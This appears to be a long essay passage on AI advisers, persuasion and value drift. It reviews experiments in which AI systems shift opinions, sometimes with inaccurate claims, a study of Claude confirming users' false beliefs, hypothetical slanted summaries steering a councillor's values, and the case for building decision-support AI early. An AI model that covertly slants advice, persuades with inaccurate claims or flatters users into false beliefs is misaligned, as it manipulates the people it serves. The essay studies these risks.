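Experiments give firmer evidence that AI systems can change opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

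*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same in two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and votes for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the study when a journal published it in March 2026. Most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased. Warning them about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards did not reduce the shift.

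*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memories for ideas and instead evaluate and build on the ones it offers. A councillor drafting a speech about the wall this way might reject half of the suggestions and still not think of the tenants, because no suggestion mentioned them.

None of these experiments shows how long the effect lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on that. AI systems and people argued for British policy proposals in text conversations with participants, typically for about 14 minutes. The AI systems changed minds more than any group of people, including 56 elite debaters whom the researchers paid to prepare. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to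 an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the team went back to the participants. Among the 2,782 who answered again, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, an AI system had been more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate to a charity. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

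So one conversation can move an opinion a long way, but most of the movement disappears within a year. This is reassuring about single conversations, but less so about an adviser that a council uses all the time. Suppose each consultation still closes 2 per cent of the gap, but the accumulated shift now fades between consultations by about 17 per cent a month, the average rate in the follow-up. However long she continues, the councillor no longer ends up close to the adviser's position, but settles at a point that depends on how often she consults the adviser.

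| Consultations | Share of the gap closed in the long run |
|---|---|
| Once a month | 10% |
| Once a week | 32% |
| Once a day | 76% |

These figures are rough, because opinions probably fade quickly at first and then more slowly, and deeply held values may behave differently from policy views. But they are consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that real-world effects may depend on how often people talk to AI systems.

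The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade, which a town would presumably not do, so their results show how much influence is possible rather than how much an ordinary adviser has. But the probable mechanism, fitting many checkable claims into a conversation, is still relevant. The AI systems made about 37 such claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A summary can also be slanted without containing any inaccurate claims, so a council could check every fact in it and find nothing wrong.

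All these studies measured opinions on particular questions. A person's opinion of a policy can change because they come to believe something new about what it would do, and the AI systems in the persuasion study mostly supplied information. Researchers have not yet shown whether talking to an AI system changes what people care about for years.

### Moral judgement in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying values directly in *Who's in Charge?*. They use about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. They treat values as deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences, and distinguish three ways an AI system could lead someone astray. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could distort his beliefs by convincing him that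 the forest is scrubland. It could distort his value judgement by pressuring him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above a forest he cares about. Or it could distort his action by writing a public comment for him that doesn't reflect his position.

Transcripts rarely reveal what somebody values, so the team mostly measured the potential for distortion, which for values means that the user hands moral judgement to the AI system. Another model rated each conversation. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 2,100 conversations were severe cases, in which the user systematically relies on the AI system for moral judgement, and about 1 in 70 were mild cases, in which the user occasionally asks its opinion on a question of values. At 100 million conversations a day, there would be nearly 50,000 severe cases daily.

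These figures don't measure value drift, because someone who asks for a moral opinion may reject it, or may accept it because it fits values he already has. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgement in the main sample. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because their method could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. It would miss the councillor with the slanted summaries, because she believes her values haven't changed.

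In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgement, nearly all the users had asked for a verdict, often on a partner or relative, and few argued with the answer. Because the model was giving them what they asked for, training it not to flatter people would solve only part of the problem. Across all three kinds of distortion, moderate or severe potential appeared in about 3 per cent of conversations on law and government, compared with 8 to 10 per cent of those on relationships and lifestyle. Advice on council business may therefore be safer than advice on most personal matters, though probably few of the users were making decisions about a town's future. The study also covers only one company's consumer product, and two of its four authors work for that company.

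### Would a second adviser notice?

A council worried about one adviser's slant could consult another, but this will help only if the two have different slants. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give very similar answers, even to open-ended requests. In one example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to fall into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

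*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim again with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, but the rest contained many other comparisons, including pickpockets and glaciers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that any two answers to the same request will look alike to some extent. Even pairs expressing different ideas passed the original threshold for similarity 20 to 32 per cent of the time. The pairs in the original study passed it two or three times as often, so they were still more alike than this would explain, but Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind.

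*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds a missing comparison with people. On a similarity scale where 1 is the maximum, repeated answers from a single model averaged 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. Switching models therefore adds some variety, but less than asking another person would.

These studies measured how similar the texts were, and similar texts can still express different opinions. Two texts can both compare time to a river but disagree about sea walls. There are also reasons to expect the models' outlooks to be somewhat similar. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that models learn from overlapping web text and are trained and fine-tuned in similar ways. If the models share a slant, a thousand towns could drift in the same direction, and a council that compared itself with its neighbours would see nothing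 unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so the council should at least ask for opposing views instead of expecting a second model to supply them.

### Tests for a legitimate change

The definition of value drift depends on what people would endorse, but a person's answer may differ before and after the change. Forethought wants AI tools to help people make choices they will endorse later, and suggests that systems which recommend articles could ask users a few days afterwards which were worthwhile. That is sensible for articles, but as a test of changed values it is close to circular. The councillor would judge the slanted summaries by the values they gave her, and would probably be grateful for them. Later approval is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong, although later regret is a good sign that something did. Sharma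 and colleagues found something similar with beliefs. Most users who had adopted false ideas that the AI system had confirmed, and had apparently acted on them, expressed continued belief rather than regret.

Asking people beforehand avoids this problem if the question is about which kinds of influence they would accept. If the council had asked her two years ago whether she wanted to give future households a weight of 0.7, she would have refused in both versions of the story, and a rule based on her answer would block moral progress along with drift. If it had asked about influences, she would have accepted arguments, visits and disagreements with colleagues, and objected to summaries that always play down the same costs, so this test would separate the two versions correctly. The test works less well for people whose standards are poor to begin with. The callous planner who would leave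 two streets outside the wall might refuse in advance to let any tenant's story affect him, but his refusal would not make such a change illegitimate. People also can't give an opinion on an experience they can't imagine, which is the difficulty with transformative choices.

Transparency seems an obvious requirement. One way to meet it is to label each summary with a warning that it may be slanted, but warnings of this kind didn't protect people in the autocomplete experiments. A stricter test is whether a person keeps her new value once she knows exactly how she came to hold it. Somebody could show the councillor ten summaries beside the original papers, with the missing costs marked. If she then drops back to 0.2, the change depended on the slant. If she stays at 0.7, she may have found reasons of her own, or she may be keeping the value out of habit.

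Exposure to rival views helps tell these apart, because she has to answer someone who still holds her old position. In the version with new reasons, she has already done this. The colleague should choose his own arguments and read the original papers, since a debate prepared by the same adviser could have the same gaps on both sides. The number of arguments also matters, because it strongly predicted persuasion in the experiments. Hearing 37 points for one side and three for the other would technically expose her to a rival view, but it would be a weak test of her new position.

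Johnson and colleagues hope that people and AI systems together will let values evolve towards a shared reflective equilibrium between principles and particular judgements. The councillor who now gives future households a weight of 0.7 might notice that she also voted to spend the town's pension reserve on a new promenade. She would have to revise one of the two positions, which would test the new weight against a decision the summaries never covered. But more than one set of principles and judgements can be coherent, and the set she reaches may depend on which cases she considers. An adviser that picks the cases can therefore steer her towards a particular equilibrium. The planner's views may already be in equilibrium even though they leave out the tenants.

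I think asking about the process beforehand is the best single test, with the stricter kind of transparency as a check. A council could apply both with little effort. Before it starts using an adviser, each member would write down the weights she gives to the main groups and the kinds of influence she would accept. Once a year she would compare her current weights with the old ones. If they had moved, she would use the original papers to explain the change to a colleague who disagreed. A fluent explanation wouldn't prove that the change was legitimate, because people are good at inventing reasons for what they already think. But the comparison could still reveal a change she hadn't noticed.

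### An adviser that holds values still

Developers could try to prevent drift by fixing an adviser to the values people hold now. Johnson and colleagues warn that this would treat today's values as the right ones and risk "stalling future social progress". People's values have changed profoundly even in recent history. An adviser fixed to the values of the period when towns drained their salt marshes as wasteland would have kept recommending drainage, and would have given councillors who began to doubt it well-written arguments for continuing.

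A weak pull towards the past could have a large effect. Suppose a town's residents learn from experience and argument, and between consultations they close 1 per cent of the remaining gap between their view of the marsh and a better one. If each consultation then cancels 2 per cent of the progress they have made, they will never get more than about a third of the way. The loop between people and models could strengthen this pull, because new models would learn from residents whom the old model had held back. Qiu and colleagues observe that current training methods treat human feedback as though AI systems could not influence it.

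Johnson and colleagues would rather developers aligned AI systems with wise reasoning than with a fixed list of values. One strategy they mention is a bias towards inaction, under which a system would hold back from any action that risks harm according to one of several conflicting norms. They add that the system would also have to identify the conflicting perspectives and avoid overconfidence. This is a sensible precaution for an agent that could sign contracts, but in an adviser on sea walls it could itself favour keeping things as they are. The high wall harms the beach, the low wall costs taxpayers money and moving the streets breaks up a neighbourhood, so every option except doing nothing violates somebody's norm, even though doing nothing would leave the tenants' homes to flood.

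Sharma and colleagues want AI systems to help people discover their own values. They think even a well-intentioned system risks disempowering people if it replaces their judgement with its own. This approach protects the councillor from drift, but it would also leave the planner's values unchallenged, unless helping him discover them includes asking why the tenants aren't among them.

On some questions an adviser can avoid favouring either side by reporting the point at which the decision would change. For the scheme that costs 50 million and prevents 100 million of damage in year 70, it would tell the council that the scheme is worth building if a household in that year counts for more than half as much as one today. The councillors would then have to argue openly about that weight, and a council in 2060 could reuse the analysis with a different weight. But the adviser would still have chosen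 to count only households, so the analysis would leave out the marsh, which a later generation might value for its own sake.

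## The case for building decision-support AI early

A council that distrusts today's AI advisers could wait for better ones. But if it has to vote on its sea wall next spring, an adviser that arrives in the autumn can't improve the vote. Several writers think humanity is in a similar position with AI itself, and that people should try to bring good decision-support tools forward. Their case has four premises:

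1. Choices that people make while AI is advancing will have lasting effects.
2. AI could soon improve those choices.
3. Deliberate effort can change which AI applications arrive first.
4. The gain exceeds the harm from misuse and from faster AI progress.

Cotton-Barratt sketched most of this in his 2024 competition announcement, where he worried about worlds in which people can automate smart actions sooner than wise ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the fullest version in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which focuses mainly on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) likens building advanced AI with our present foresight to landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock to find out whether there is air, where anyone who survived would have done so by luck.

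Arel's *Artificial Wisdom* adds that people could keep AI systems under control and still use them very unwisely. He wants to "strap" wisdom to AI as it takes off, as long as this doesn't divert so much effort from controlling AI that control fails.

### How long the choices will last

These writers have in mind choices such as whether governments agree to develop AI more slowly, who may use the most powerful systems, and whether AI systems should have rights. Some of these choices could be very hard to reverse; for example, a small group that used AI to seize power might also use it to stay in power.

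The case for building decision-support AI early holds even if the present is not the most influential time in history. People in many periods have thought their own time was decisive. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present were the most influential time ever, given how many centuries may follow. But today's decisions can still deserve care, just as a council has good reason to choose its wall carefully even if a later council will face a bigger decision.

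Cluelessness is a more serious difficulty, because people can know that a choice will last without knowing which option is better. The case is therefore strongest for tools that help people avoid outcomes almost everyone would regret, such as extinction.

### Insight and incentives

A councillor who faces re-election in three years may know that a low sea wall is the best option over 80 years and still vote to build nothing, because voters will notice the tax rise long before they notice the rising sea. A better forecast would only give her a more precise estimate of the long-term benefits she is already ignoring. Similarly, a government may understand the dangers of rapid AI development and continue because it expects its rivals to.

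Supporters of early tools reply that some tools could change the incentives. Two governments might both prefer to slow down but each fear that the other would cheat. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose AI systems that could search for agreements using each side's confidential information, and inspectors that could check compliance without leaking secrets. For the councillor, the pressure would have to come from voters. Forethought expects that if many people have access to similar analyses, it will be harder to mislead them. Her voters could then see how much future damage she was accepting to avoid the tax rise.

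This works only if people consult the analysis and trust it. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a reader worried that half the public would consider such a system left-wing and the other half right-wing, even if it was perfectly fair. Forethought also points out that whoever brings the tool into an organisation risks their reputation, so nobody may champion it even if the organisation would benefit. For example, a town clerk who introduced an AI adviser would be blamed for its first bad report but would get no credit if its advice prevented a flood in year 60.

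In a competition entry summarised by AI Impacts, Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley suggest starting with institutions that already advise governments, such as RAND. AI systems there would at first summarise experts' views, and would later help reframe the discussion by answering questions officials should have asked but didn't. The tools would then reach people with power, though those people could still ignore the answers. Decision support will probably help most where people already want a better outcome but lack either information or a way to trust one another.

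### Would the market build them anyway?

If good advice is valuable, companies have a reason to sell it without encouragement. The forecasting start-ups that nearly matched the best human forecasters by mid-2026 are evidence for this.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that nobody is likely to bring an important application forward by decades. They think a deliberate effort might gain only weeks or months for the most profitable applications, but many months or even years for less profitable or harder to imagine ones. An adviser that saves a property company money has an obvious buyer, but one that mainly benefits people who will live in the town in year 70 doesn't, because those who gain most can't pay for it.

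They describe several ways to speed up a particular application:

- **Data.** Researchers could collect examples of a skill, such as spotting serious errors in plans, and ways to score it.
- **Scaffolding.** Engineers could build software around an existing model that guides it through a task.
- **Computing power.** Advocates could persuade companies and governments to spend more of it on useful applications, which will matter more as AI systems do more of the research.
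- **Adoption.** Designers could improve the interface, and institutions could prepare to use a tool before it is ready.

The benefits of building decision-support AI early may not last. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that early projects might displace work that companies would have done, or produce something that anyone could easily copy a year later. It recommends datasets over software tied to one model, because datasets are more likely to remain useful when the model changes. It also argues that a temporary lead can be enough if it comes at a crucial time.

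The value of a temporary lead depends on when the decisions come. Suppose an important decision is equally likely to come at any point in the next ten years, and an effort brings a tool forward by six months. There is a 5 per cent chance that the decision falls in those six months. If the tool would cut the chance of a serious mistake from 30 to 20 per cent, the effort lowers the overall chance by half a percentage point. If the decision is instead equally likely to come at any point in a two-year period that includes those six months, the reduction is 2.5 points. The case for early tools is much stronger if major decisions cluster around the time the tools would arrive.

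Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this, and that possibly more than half should later. They offer no calculation for either figure. Their argument for moving some people into the work is clearer than their argument for any particular share.

### Who else would use them

Suppose a property company uses the same scenario-planning tool as the town. The council can afford 50 runs, and the company can afford 50,000. The company finds out which fields the town will need for a wider wall, buys them, and sells them to the town for four times what it paid. Both sides had access to the tool, but the town is worse off than if neither had.

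Forethought acknowledges that tools for strategic awareness could help people scheme at everyone else's expense, and that if more computation keeps producing better foresight, rich users could outmanoeuvre or manipulate the rest. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists*, a forum post, adds that such users could spend their gains on still better foresight. It also points out that coordination can be harmful, as it is in cartels.

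Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry about small cliques and about tools that let people bind themselves to a course of action. The property company might publicly commit an AI agent to suing the town into bankruptcy unless the council moved the wall. The council might respond by binding itself never to negotiate. Each side would then have a reason to commit first, before it had thought properly.

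One remedy is to distribute the tools widely, though the example of the fields shows that equal access isn't enough when results depend on computing power. A public body could pay for the council's runs, or the developer could publish the main findings for every town. The same forum post also recommends favouring technology that is better suited to good uses than bad ones. For example, a tool that checks published plans against their own evidence mainly helps the people whom the plans affect, while one that predicts how each councillor will respond to pressure mainly helps whoever is applying it.

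Forethought's best guess is that the tools for strategic awareness will do more good than harm, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting. Arel is less sure about one of his own designs, an AI system that would forecast the effects of decisions. The system could refuse to help with plans that raised the risk of catastrophe, or try to talk the user out of them, but he fears that misaligned AI agents might use such forecasting too. He wants more research before anyone tries to speed up its development.

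### Faster AI progress

Better reasoning is useful for many things, including building more powerful AI systems. If people need time to make AI safe, an AI adviser that shortens that time could do more harm than good.

Forethought replies that some tools, such as those for negotiation, have little to do with core AI research. These tools might speed up AI progress by attracting investment, but they might also slow it down by drawing talented people away from that research. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Other tools, especially those that automate research, could speed up AI progress significantly, and Forethought would count the lost time as a drawback.

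It can be hard to tell whether a tool would do more good than harm. One competition entry proposed training language models to combine information from different contexts and work out what follows, because philosophers need this skill. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, liked the paper but guessed that success would be harmful overall, because the benefit to philosophy wouldn't justify the advance in dangerous capabilities.

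People could also try to slow down dangerous applications. Forethought supports some of this work but thinks speeding up good applications is usually easier and more cooperative, since one team can build a useful tool without anyone's agreement, while a delay fails if a single competitor goes ahead. But one team can also build a dangerous application without anyone's agreement. Work on good applications therefore improves the order in which applications arrive only if it speeds up the good ones more than the dangerous ones.

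### The wisdom explosion

Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* offers a more ambitious reason for starting early. In an intelligence explosion, an AI system would improve itself, and the improved system would be better at making further improvements. Leong proposes aiming for a similar process with wisdom, in which wise advisers would help people build wiser ones. The improvement would take place in a group of people and AI systems, preferably spread across several cooperating organisations, rather than inside a single machine.

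He thinks this would be safer, partly because reckless people are less likely to want wisdom and would have more trouble producing it. Their bad judgement would hold the system back because they would be part of it. If they did succeed, they might realise how foolish they had been. He also suggests that the process might work with fairly weak models, since the wisest people aren't always the cleverest, though he admits that newer models that do better with more computation while answering make this less likely.

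Much of this depends on how wisdom is defined, which Leong deliberately leaves open. If wisdom includes caring about other people, a reckless company may well have little use for it. If it only means avoiding large errors, the callous planner would want it, but it wouldn't make him reconsider.

Leong's reason for expecting a feedback loop is that wiser people are better at recognising good advice and questioning their assumptions. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the improvements would keep growing. Suppose the first adviser improves a group's judgement by 10 points on some scale, and each improvement leads to another that is *k* times as large. If *k* is less than 1, the total is

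10 / (1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.6, the group gains 25 points in total and then stops improving. An explosion needs *k* to stay at 1 or more for several rounds, and nobody has measured *k*. The group would also have to recognise an adviser wiser than itself in every round, and if it chose by agreement, it could grow more confident without growing wiser. Leong says debating the idea would be worthwhile even if such an explosion proved impossible.

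### Better plans for the same ends

AI advice may also improve unevenly, since developers can score forecasts but not judgements about what is worth wanting. Cotton-Barratt's announcement defines philosophy as trying to find answers by thinking, without being able to observe them. The lack of observable answers also makes it hard to train AI systems to do philosophy.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, has warned for years that AI could speed up technology more than philosophy. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future may depend on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly, and that this makes the arrival of advanced AI more dangerous. The callous planner is a small example of this problem. Better strategic tools would help him find ten more savings like the two streets, but wouldn't help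 him judge whether he ought to make them.

The obvious reply is to build tools for thinking about ends as well. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include AI for philosophy on their list because people might otherwise make subtle but catastrophic moral errors. In his competition entry, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests a modest version, in which AI could map the philosophical literature and show which objections nobody has answered. Readers could check such a map against the papers. David Manley was encouraged by tools like this, which don't need to be wise to help people think, but was hesitant about AI systems reaching philosophical conclusions on people's behalf. Delaney is similarly cautious, but a commenter on his post *Tentatively against making AIs "wise"*, who was preparing a series on wise AI, took the opposite position.

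These proposals show that AI could help people decide what goals to pursue, but they don't show that this help will keep pace with help on strategy. Dai's concern is therefore a stronger objection to speeding up whichever tools are easiest to build than to the whole case for building decision-support AI early. Funding a tool for examining values may do more good than funding another forecasting system, even if progress is slower and harder to measure.

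### Keeping options open

Another response to slow progress on which ends to pursue is to delay the choices that depend on the answer. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then hold a "long reflection" about what kind of future would be best. He guesses that it would be worth reflecting for centuries or more before making any major irreversible change. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill treats a full long reflection as an ideal that people could approach by keeping many options open and letting societies try different ways of living.

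The economist Robin Hanson objects that a long reflection would need an authority strong enough to stop everyone from acting for centuries, and that such an authority could do lasting damage. MacAskill recognizes part of this problem, saying that people may have to make some institutions permanent, such as protections for free debate, to prevent one set of values from taking over permanently.

Early decision support conflicts with the long reflection if people use AI to settle moral questions quickly, or if the work speeds up AI so much that less time remains for thought. But the long reflection also depends on good decisions now. A town that wants future residents to choose between a higher wall and moving inland must stop developers from building on the reserved land, and someone must notice when the chance to move is about to disappear. Similarly, governments that wanted time to reflect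 would need to foresee threats, agree on limits and check that everyone was keeping to them. Forecasting, negotiation and verification tools are meant to help with these tasks.

The two ideas fit together best if the early tools help people avoid catastrophe and keep options open, while people take longer to decide on their ultimate goals. The division isn't perfect, because the council has to decide which options are worth the resources needed to keep them open.

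### Money, prototypes and stated aims

By late 2026, some of the tools existed, including automated forecasters and AI mediators for small groups, and a few organisations were funding more. The 2024 competition had $25,000 in prizes. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks between July and October 2025 working on prototypes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The foundation said it hoped to prevent catastrophic errors of judgement and to stop small groups from exploiting less coordinated ones. According to an undated reply on Forethought's newsletter, several projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, but plans for further fellowships were uncertain.

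*Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning* offered larger grants, of $100,000 to $1 million, for projects lasting six months to two years, and invited proposals until at least 30 January 2026. Such a grant is enough to build and test a tool, but perhaps not to get governments to use it. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs Elicit and judged the 2024 competition, thought afterwards that the area needed a lot of work. He added that he and other founders were open to arguments about which kinds of reasoning their companies should improve.

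The largest AI developers have stated related aims for their models. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to help people reflect in ways they would endorse and see more clearly by their own standards. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on Claude in ways they would approve of on reflection, such as asking for code they don't want to learn to write. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to respect users' intellectual autonomy, help them make their own best decisions and never steer them towards the model's own agenda.

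Both documents describe how a model should treat the person using it. They give much less attention to people who are affected by a decision but never join the conversation, in the town's case the tenants and everyone who will live there in year 70. They also don't commit either company to using its computing power for decision support before more profitable uses, which is the help Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt most need from developers.
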